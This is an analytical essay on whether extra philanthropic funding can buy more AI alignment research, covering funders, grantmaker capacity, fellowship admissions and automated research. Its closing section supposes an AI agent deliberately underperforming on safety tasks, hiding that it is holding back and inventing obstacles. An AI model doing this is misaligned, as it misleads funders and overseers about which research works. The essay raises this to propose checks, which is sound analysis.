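When AISI announced the winners, it wrote that the applications made it optimistic about what the field could do with sustained support. It later doubted that it would run a similar round in 2026, though it expects to run other academic grant programmes. It gave no reason for the doubt. The coalition may have run out of money or staff, or AISI may have changed its priorities.

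At the exchange rate OpenAI used for its contribution, £27 million is about $36 million, the same as Coefficient's single grant to Redwood. AISI and its partners had to sift through more than 800 applications and coach 101 teams to spend that much, while Coefficient had to investigate one organisation it had supported from early on. A funder with a lot of money and three investigators will naturally favour large grants to groups it knows, whether or not the 60 small projects would have been better value.

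### Doubts about the evaluators' judgement

Hiring more evaluators helps only if they can recognise good work. One commenter under Mendel's post had earlier criticised nearly all the major funders. After three calls with Coefficient, the commenter thought it could fund research on the hardest parts of alignment but mostly didn't, because few of its grantmakers understood those parts well, though Mendel was a partial exception. Most people who talk to grantmakers want money for something specific, which makes frank discussion about research difficult. The commenter also conceded that researchers who hold this view are often bad at explaining the case for the more practical, experimental work that Coefficient prefers, so its staff may understandably not trust them.

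Coefficient said in its 2025 call that its list of topics was biased towards areas its evaluators knew, and was not meant to be a list of the most important ones. It set a high bar for conceptual research on the risks of powerful AI and for entirely new approaches to aligning systems far more capable than people, both of which seem close to what the critic wants.

A high bar for unfamiliar work can be reasonable. Suppose a proposal scores 8 in a pool averaging 5. If reviewers' scores in its field have a reliability of 0.4, its expected quality is 6.2. A proposal with the same score in a field they know less about, where the reliability is 0.2, has an expected quality of 5.6. With a bar of 6, the funder should accept the first and reject the second, even if it has nothing against the second field. Hiring a specialist would raise the reliability and help the funder accept more of that field's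 good proposals, which is close to what Mendel's colleague described.

But the critic has a more serious complaint, which is that the grantmakers may share a mistaken view of what matters. If they do, hiring more people like them would distribute more money without improving the choices, and the rejected proposals they rated highest would be the ones that best fit that view. Reviewing rejected proposals can't reveal this error if the same people do the reviewing.

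The critic suggested letting respected researchers give out some of the money part-time, which would also ease the staff shortage. The critic had sent Coefficient a list of about ten candidates, many of whom didn't want to leave research for a grantmaking job. A funder could test the idea by giving the same set of rejected proposals to its own staff and to a group of such researchers. If both picked similar proposals, the difference in outlook would matter less than the critic thinks. If they picked very different ones, the funder would learn that its bar depends heavily on whom it hires, but not which group was right.

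### Money promised and money granted

The staff shortage could get much worse if the new AI fortunes reach philanthropy quickly. In September 2026, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that AI wealth might add around $40 billion a year to American giving. This figure builds on an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion of new philanthropic assets. It assumes that donors spend a tenth of their assets each year. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) stresses that the figure is a projection and that nobody has committed the money. The figure also covers every cause, from malaria to the arts.

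Anthropic has since gone public, but its founders' pledges are still mostly in shares. Berger had "basically no idea" how much would come to Coefficient, because the donors will each decide for themselves.

A funder's wealth can far exceed its grants. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, held a stake in the company worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), and gave away about $41 million that year, or 0.02% of that amount. The foundation approved $1 billion of grants over the following months and has paid out several hundred million, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the same tax filing.

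| Source | Pledged or expected | Approved or given | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's co-founders | 80% of their equity ($112 billion at the listing price) | No total announced | For each founder to decide |
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion, with no end date | $41 million in 2025; $1 billion approved in the eight months to December 2026 | Mostly health, resilience to AI, jobs and communities |
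| Coefficient Giving | About $2 billion in 2026 | Over $1 billion in 2025 | All causes; about $1 billion for AI in 2026 |

Little of the OpenAI Foundation's money has visibly gone to alignment. In mid-2026, Wojciech Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* reported that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million of grants for AI resilience. The programme covers four areas: keeping AI models under human control, biological threats, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. If each area received an equal share, which is only a guess, alignment and related work would get a little over $30 million, slightly less than the Alignment Project. The foundation has announced larger sums for other purposes, including over $125 million for health data (Mahajan and Trefethen, *Public Data for Health*, 2026) and $50 million for 163 community organisations (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting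 Communities*, 2026).

Coefficient's growth is more relevant to alignment, and most of it has come from its existing main donor. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) described that donor, Good Ventures, as eager to give faster. Other donors contributed over $200 million of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient directed in 2025, more than double the year before. Muehlhauser wrote that Coefficient was also advising dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions to give. Much of the new money may therefore depend on the same few people who already say they are overstretched. Hazell thinks donors would also give more if there were more grantmakers to find and check projects for them.

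Suppose 5% of the projected $40 billion went to AI safety. That would add $2 billion a year to the billion or so that funders already expect to give, and 30 to 60 grantmakers would have to direct $50 million to $100 million each. Muehlhauser thinks a single hire could plausibly direct $100 million in a year. But 60 people could direct that much only by making grants more like Redwood's than AISI's, and small or unfamiliar projects would find it even harder to get anyone to read their proposals.

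The pledged money could also fail to arrive. Stan points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on the value of those companies' shares. A fall in AI stocks would shrink the new donors' fortunes all at once, much as the failure of FTX shrank donors' fortunes in 2022. Researchers who had left other jobs because of the pledges would then have to compete for what remained.

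## Would more money bring in better proposals and researchers?

A funder can't learn about people who never applied by re-scoring its rejected proposals, following up with the applicants or choosing among them by lottery. Some non-applicants hadn't heard about the money. Others knew about it but expected to be rejected, were settled in another field, or needed six months to prepare a plan and had only three weeks.

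Many of these people might apply if the funder had more to spend, especially if it advertised the money widely and they thought it had become less selective. Economists call the strength of this response the *elasticity of supply*. If a 10% larger budget brings in 5% more good proposals, the elasticity is 0.5.

In the shallow pool, ten proposals are worth 9 units each and 90 are worth 1 unit each, and the funder can afford ten grants. Suppose the funder doubles its budget and the news brings in some new applicants the following year.

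| New good proposals | Value of 20 grants | Gain over the original ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 |
| 5 | 140 | 50 |
| 10 | 180 | 90 |

The original near misses are worth 1 unit each in every row, so a donor who judged the field by them would expect doubling the budget to add 10 units. That estimate could be off by a factor of nine.

### What it costs to redirect a scientist

The best estimate of how researchers respond to money comes from NIH calls for proposals that set funds aside for topics the agency wants studied. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) compared the technical terms in these calls with those in each scientist's earlier papers, then estimated how much the similarity and the money affected who applied.

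Scientists needed much more money to change what they work on. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a blog post that reproduces the abstract of an early draft of Myers's paper, reports that a shift of one standard deviation in a project's similarity to a scientist's past work takes a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. An example in Myers's appendix shows how small that shift is. A virologist has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. An average next project would be a vaccine against SIV, the monkey relative of HIV. A project one standard deviation closer to the old work would be a trial of a dengue vaccine, again in monkeys. The virologist would choose the SIV project over the dengue trial only for about four times as much grant money.

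The estimate refers to *expected* money, which depends on both the chance of winning and the size of the grant. A 5% chance of $1 million is worth $50,000 on average. A funder could quadruple that by offering $4 million grants, or by keeping grants at $1 million and funding one applicant in five. So a lower bar can attract people as effectively as bigger grants can, provided they know about it. But each new applicant lowers everyone else's chances, which partly offsets the effect. According to a summary of the draft by the American Council on Science and Health (ACSH), scientists wanted about $80,000 more for each extra competitor.

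Money also mattered much less than how closely a call matched a scientist's existing work. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to a call had roughly 100 times as much effect on whether a scientist applied as being at the 80th percentile. The cheapest people to recruit to alignment are therefore probably those whose work is already close to it, such as researchers who study why machine learning systems fail.

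Some of those people may change only how they describe their work. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023), which compares European Union and NIH programmes, found that funders' priorities clearly changed the projects they paid for but had a more modest effect on the resulting papers. The change may also be temporary. ACSH notes that many of the scientists in Myers's data returned to their old topics when the grant ended.

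Even so, redirecting researchers can be worth the expense. The targeted calls seemed to attract more productive scientists, and Myers concluded that this might more than offset the extra cost. Funders may also have cheaper ways to get more research. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham estimated in 2025 that dividing existing science budgets better among researchers would produce the same gain as increasing those budgets by about 40%. But they also found it hard to predict who should get more, so funders can't count on achieving that gain.

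Alignment researchers are probably easier to recruit than virologists. A biologist who changes topic may need several pieces of equipment that each cost more than $100,000, while a machine learning researcher can often use the same computers as before. Students and recent graduates may also switch more easily because they have invested less in any one subject. Established researchers, who could supervise the newcomers, are likely to respond least to new funding.

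### Three weeks and 1,700 applications

In 2022, FTX's founders tested how people would respond to a sudden offer of a lot of money. FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund* opened a call for proposals in late February with a deadline of March 21. The fund published lists of projects it wanted, kept the application form short and publicised the call on Twitter. The call covered biosecurity, economic growth and other causes as well as AI.

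More than 1,700 people or groups applied, and by June the Future Fund had made 69 grants from the call. It had also given more than 100 "regrantors" their own budgets to spend on projects they thought promising, and its staff had found projects themselves. The fund compared the results of the three approaches. The table uses figures from its first public review of its grants.

| Route | Grants | Total | Average | What the fund thought |
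|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open call | 69 | $26 million | $380,000 | Fewer new founders than it had hoped |
| Regrantors | 168 | $31 million | $185,000 | Mostly projects it would otherwise have missed |
| Staff | 25 | $73 million | $2.9 million | Good, but others would have funded the best ones |

The fund had money to spare for its open call, since it had set aside over $100 million for the regrantors alone. It also received plenty of plausible proposals. First reviewers gave about 340 applications at least six out of ten, which meant they deserved fairly close consideration. The fund paid for about 61 of these and eight of the rest, so some 280 applications that had made a good first impression went unfunded.

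The fund was disappointed by who applied. It had hoped for technology founders who cared about existential risk but had never worked on it. Most of the applications it liked came from people already in the field or in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good with limited resources. Many other applicants seemed to have forced an existing project to fit the fund's interests. Some asked for tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, but the fund wanted projects that would start small and grow if they worked.

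Through the open call, the fund did find a few people it might have missed. It gave $1.5 million to Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, to work on alignment theory with students and colleagues. That was nearly a third of the $5 million that went to AI through the call, so the results for alignment depend heavily on a few grants.

A reader pointed out that three weeks was very little time for someone with a full-time job to come up with a good project in an unfamiliar field. Another, who had connections to both effective altruism and cryptocurrency, didn't hear about the fund until mid-April, after the deadline. The call therefore measured how many people had a suitable idea ready in March 2022, far fewer than might have developed one within a year.

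The regrantors did better partly because they knew particular people and could act fast. One read a law student's paper on the treaty banning biological weapons and offered to pay the student to work on biosecurity policy. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, in time for the student to turn down a law firm. Regranting took less than half as much of the fund's staff time per dollar as the open call, though that figure may leave out the regrantors' own time. More than half of the regrantors had made no grants by June.

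The fund planned to review the programme properly in the autumn and to try recruiting founders directly, but FTX collapsed in November. Open Philanthropy then invited grantees who had lost their funding to apply to it (Stern, *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*). The rush of applications to other funders in 2023 came partly from people FTX's money had attracted. So the supply of applicants does seem to have responded to the money, but it took a year or more, and much of the response came after the money had gone.

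### Finding a founder for a missing project

Coefficient Giving has since had a similar experience to the Future Fund's. In late 2025, it wrote that perhaps most of the activities that would improve the outcome of advanced AI had no significant project behind them, mainly because neither it nor other funders received promising applications. Its examples included tools to detect dangerous AI behaviour in everyday use, better ways to record AI incidents, and technology to check whether countries are keeping to an AI treaty.

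Coefficient sometimes fills such gaps through active grantmaking, adapting each plan to the founder's strengths and views. It has done this several times and considers the results very successful. It was also hiring a recruiter to help find founders, and offered $5,000 to whoever referred the person it hired.

A project may attract few applications because nobody can do the work, because the people who can are busy or have never thought of it, or because they disagree with Coefficient that it is worthwhile. A funder could learn which reason is most common by recording how many people it approaches about each gap, how many accept, and why the others refuse. If most candidates accepted once asked, the field would have many capable people who never apply on their own. If Coefficient had to approach 50 people to find one founder, the shortage of people would be real.

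The most detailed example is a grant that Jake Mendel describes in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*. Jason Gross asked for $10,000 of computing time for an experiment. Mendel talked to Gross a few times and encouraged a more ambitious plan. After more conversations, now including Rajashree Agrawal, Mendel gave the two of them $1 million to start something in formal software verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program does what it should. They founded a company called Theorem, which joined the start-up programme Y Combinator and then raised money at one of the highest valuations in its group.

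An ordinary grantmaker would have seen only a $10,000 request. Whether it approved or rejected the request, it would not have learned that the applicant could make good use of 100 times as much. If rejected, the proposal would have counted as a $10,000 near miss. If many applicants ask for what they think they can get, the total requested in a funder's near misses will understate what those applicants could usefully spend.

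The grant's effect on alignment is harder to judge. Gross and Agrawal say they would have been very unlikely to attempt something so ambitious without it, but investors were clearly interested in the company, so it might have raised its first million elsewhere. A high valuation also reflects expected profit more than safety. Mendel said he was reasonably excited about the field, partly because verified software might make it harder for AI systems to cheat on their training tasks.

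Mendel also chose this case because it went well. Suppose a grantmaker turned ten small requests into grants of $1 million each, and one led to a company like Theorem while the other nine achieved no more than the original experiments. The funder would have paid about $10 million for one success. That could still be worth the price, but nobody can judge that from the successful grant alone.

### Are the rejected fellows spare talent?

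Many people enter alignment through fellowships, which pay them to do a research project under an experienced mentor. These programmes reject far more people than they admit. MATS, one of the best known, made offers to about 120 of the roughly 2,200 people who applied for summer 2026, or 5.5%, according to its *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* (2026). In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek (2026) found that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete a fellowship in 2026.

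These rates exaggerate how many people are left out, because many candidates apply to several programmes. If the same 1,000 people apply to five programmes with 50 places each, every programme admits only 5%, but a quarter of the applicants could get a place. Some also apply again the next year. *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, another MATS analysis, counts 567 returning applicants in the summer 2026 round, about a quarter of that round's applicants.

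MATS's selection data suggest that some of the rejected applicants were good. A language model scored the applications for its main research track, and the top 600 or so went on to the mentors. MATS also let through 14 people whose scores were too low but who had done very well on a coding test. Mentors listed five of them for an offer or the waiting list, but none of the 14 lowest-scoring people who had got through on their scores.

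Another 14 people who scored below the cutoff had trained with Neel Nanda, a MATS mentor, and eight of them made a list. The groups are tiny, and Nanda may have listed some of his own trainees. MATS also notes that none of the 892 other applicants below the cutoff made a list, but hardly any of them had the chance to impress a mentor, so this isn't evidence that they were weak.

Other evidence points the other way. Mentors in the main track listed only 147 of the 791 people who reached them. Some may have stopped once they had enough names, but most finalists evidently weren't so strong that mentors felt they had to list them. Żurek also reports that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. If a programme has money for an empty place and still rejects the next applicant, more money won't necessarily change its decision. It may think the applicant is too weak, or that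 a mentor's time is too valuable to spend on an average fellow.

The programmes could find out how much talent they are losing by comparing the later careers of fellows with those of people who just missed a place. They already have the scores and contact details, though they might need applicants' consent. Few, if any, seem to have published such a comparison.

### Can money buy supervision?

Capable people may still be hard to employ. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that the field was short of senior researchers to supervise junior ones. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few people well, so even organisations with money to hire look for people who need little help. They rely most on a recommendation from someone they trust who has worked with the candidate, because a bad hire uses up supervision they can't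 replace.

The findings are impressions from interviews, and MATS was raising money for its own training at the time. An earlier MATS round also complicates them, because would-be mentors for winter 2024–25 wanted 223 fellows in total and MATS expected to have places for 80. With 87 people offering to mentor, that round had enough willing mentors, although it may not have had enough who were good enough for MATS.

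The later cohort had about 100 mentors for 120 fellows, or 1.2 fellows each, while the average would-be mentor had requested 2.6. If the later mentors had wanted as many, they would have had room for more than 250 fellows. One way to reconcile this with the interviews is that guiding a fellow for a few months, while MATS pays the stipend and helps manage the project, is much easier than employing a junior researcher for years. So with more funding, fellowships could probably grow faster than the organisations that hire their graduates, and many of the extra fellows might then struggle to find jobs.

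Money can help existing supervisors do a little more. MATS employs research managers, who meet fellows regularly and help keep their projects on course. In a survey after the winter 2023–24 round, the median mentor told MATS that this support had let them accomplish 10% more, and valued it at $3,000. If that held for 100 mentors, the gain would equal the work of ten more. Żurek adds that good research managers don't need to be great researchers, which makes them easier to find in principle, though they are currently among the hardest people to hire.

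Training new supervisors takes longer. Suppose a field has 100 senior researchers who each guide two juniors for two years, and a fifth of those juniors are then ready to supervise others. The field will have 140 supervisors after two years and 196 after four. Money would pay the juniors' salaries, but it couldn't help them gain experience any faster. If only a tenth of the juniors were ready, doubling the number of supervisors would take nearly eight years.

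Recruiting experienced people from other fields would be quicker, if they were willing to come. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 professionals with an average of 15 years' experience who called moving into AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. Higher pay might help, but some of the difficulty probably comes from employers who want both long experience and detailed knowledge of AI safety, a combination very few people outside the field can have.

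Founders may also be scarce, but the evidence for this is weak. Żurek found only anecdotes and could not establish whether the field lacks founders or support for the ones it has. The review also relies heavily on publications by MATS and Coefficient, which have both been hiring or raising money, and Żurek had been in the field for only four months.

### Applications that cost nothing to write

AI is making the applicant pool an even worse measure of how much good work a field could do. Researchers had a reason to send only their better ideas when writing a proposal took weeks, but a language model can now produce a fluent one in minutes.

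NIH (2025) reported that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 applications in a single round. It limited each investigator to six a year and refused to consider any application that AI had substantially written. The limit took effect in September 2025 and, according to Ohio State University's *NIH policy update* (2025), applied to a full calendar year from January 2026. NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025) also reminds reviewers that they may not use AI to write their critiques.

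The NIH expected the limit to affect relatively few investigators. A similar limit would do little to help an alignment funder if the extra applications came from thousands of new people who each sent one. Suppose applications to AISI's Alignment Project doubled from 800 to 1,600, and the extra 800 added no good ideas. If AISI had enough reviewers to read each of the 800 applications four times, they could read each of the 1,600 only twice. If those reviewers were as consistent as the Norwegian ones, reliability would fall from 0.57 to 0.4, and AISI would fund worse projects even though it had just as many good ones to choose from.

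Polished writing would also become less informative, so funders would have to look for signs of ability that are harder to fake. The Future Fund preferred prototypes to abstract descriptions, but AI can now build many prototypes too. MATS tests some applicants' research judgement, and *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* (2026) mentions a "Cheated" label for those who misuse AI tools. Track records and personal recommendations are harder to fake, but relying on them favours people already known in the field. A funder using its money to attract outsiders would then find it harder to recognise the good ones.

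Funders and fellowships can also use AI. MATS used language models to screen and score its applicants in 2026, although Żurek found that most people who run such programmes are very sceptical of the idea. The coding-test results partly support the sceptics, because the model's scores would have excluded five people whom mentors wanted.

### Buying research from AI agents

If AI agents can do alignment research, a funder may be able to buy more of it without finding many more people. *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, by a member of Apollo Research, proposes grants that grow in stages. A team would first show that its automated method produces more useful results as it spends more on computing, for example by finding more distinct signs of dangerous goals inside a model. The funder would then quickly offer more money as long as extra spending kept producing more useful results.

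| Stage | Staff and other costs | Computing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | $2 million | $3 million | $5 million |
| Expansion | $4 million | $10 million | $14 million |
| Full scale | $8 million | $100 million | $108 million |

Between the first stage and the last, spending on computing grows 33-fold and spending on people and overheads only fourfold. A field with a few dozen teams like this could absorb billions of dollars, even if it had few other researchers. The article says that few such proposals appear among those funders have rejected because ambitious people assume the answer would be no. It argues that funders would have to announce the grants publicly to change this.

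The method works best where a computer can measure progress, such as in systems that monitor AI agents for bad behaviour. The author considered conceptual research the most valuable target but found that models were much worse at it than at programming. The article appears to predate the models of late 2026, so this may have changed. One commenter worried that teams would improve their chosen measure without making AI much safer. The author accepted this could happen and thought funders should stop a programme if it did.

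AI agents also don't remove the need for supervision. The people MATS interviewed said senior engineers got much more from AI tools than junior ones, who often accepted bad code without noticing. The interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years, and judgement about what to study and whether to trust the results to become more valuable. If they are right, money spent on agents will make experienced researchers more productive and scarcer.

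An agent might also do poor work deliberately, for example if its training had left it inclined to resist some kinds of research. Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 coding tasks when a team describes them as ordinary software work, but only 30 of 100 equally hard tasks when the team describes them as safety research, and it doesn't disclose that it is holding back. A dollar spent on safety research would then buy 60% as many solved tasks as a dollar spent on other work.

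If the agent abandoned solutions that worked or invented obstacles, the funder could lose more than the work itself, because it might wrongly conclude that a promising idea had failed and stop paying for it. A team could check for this by including tasks it has already solved, or by describing the same task to the agent in different ways. Someone experienced enough to recognise a good solution would still have to review the results.
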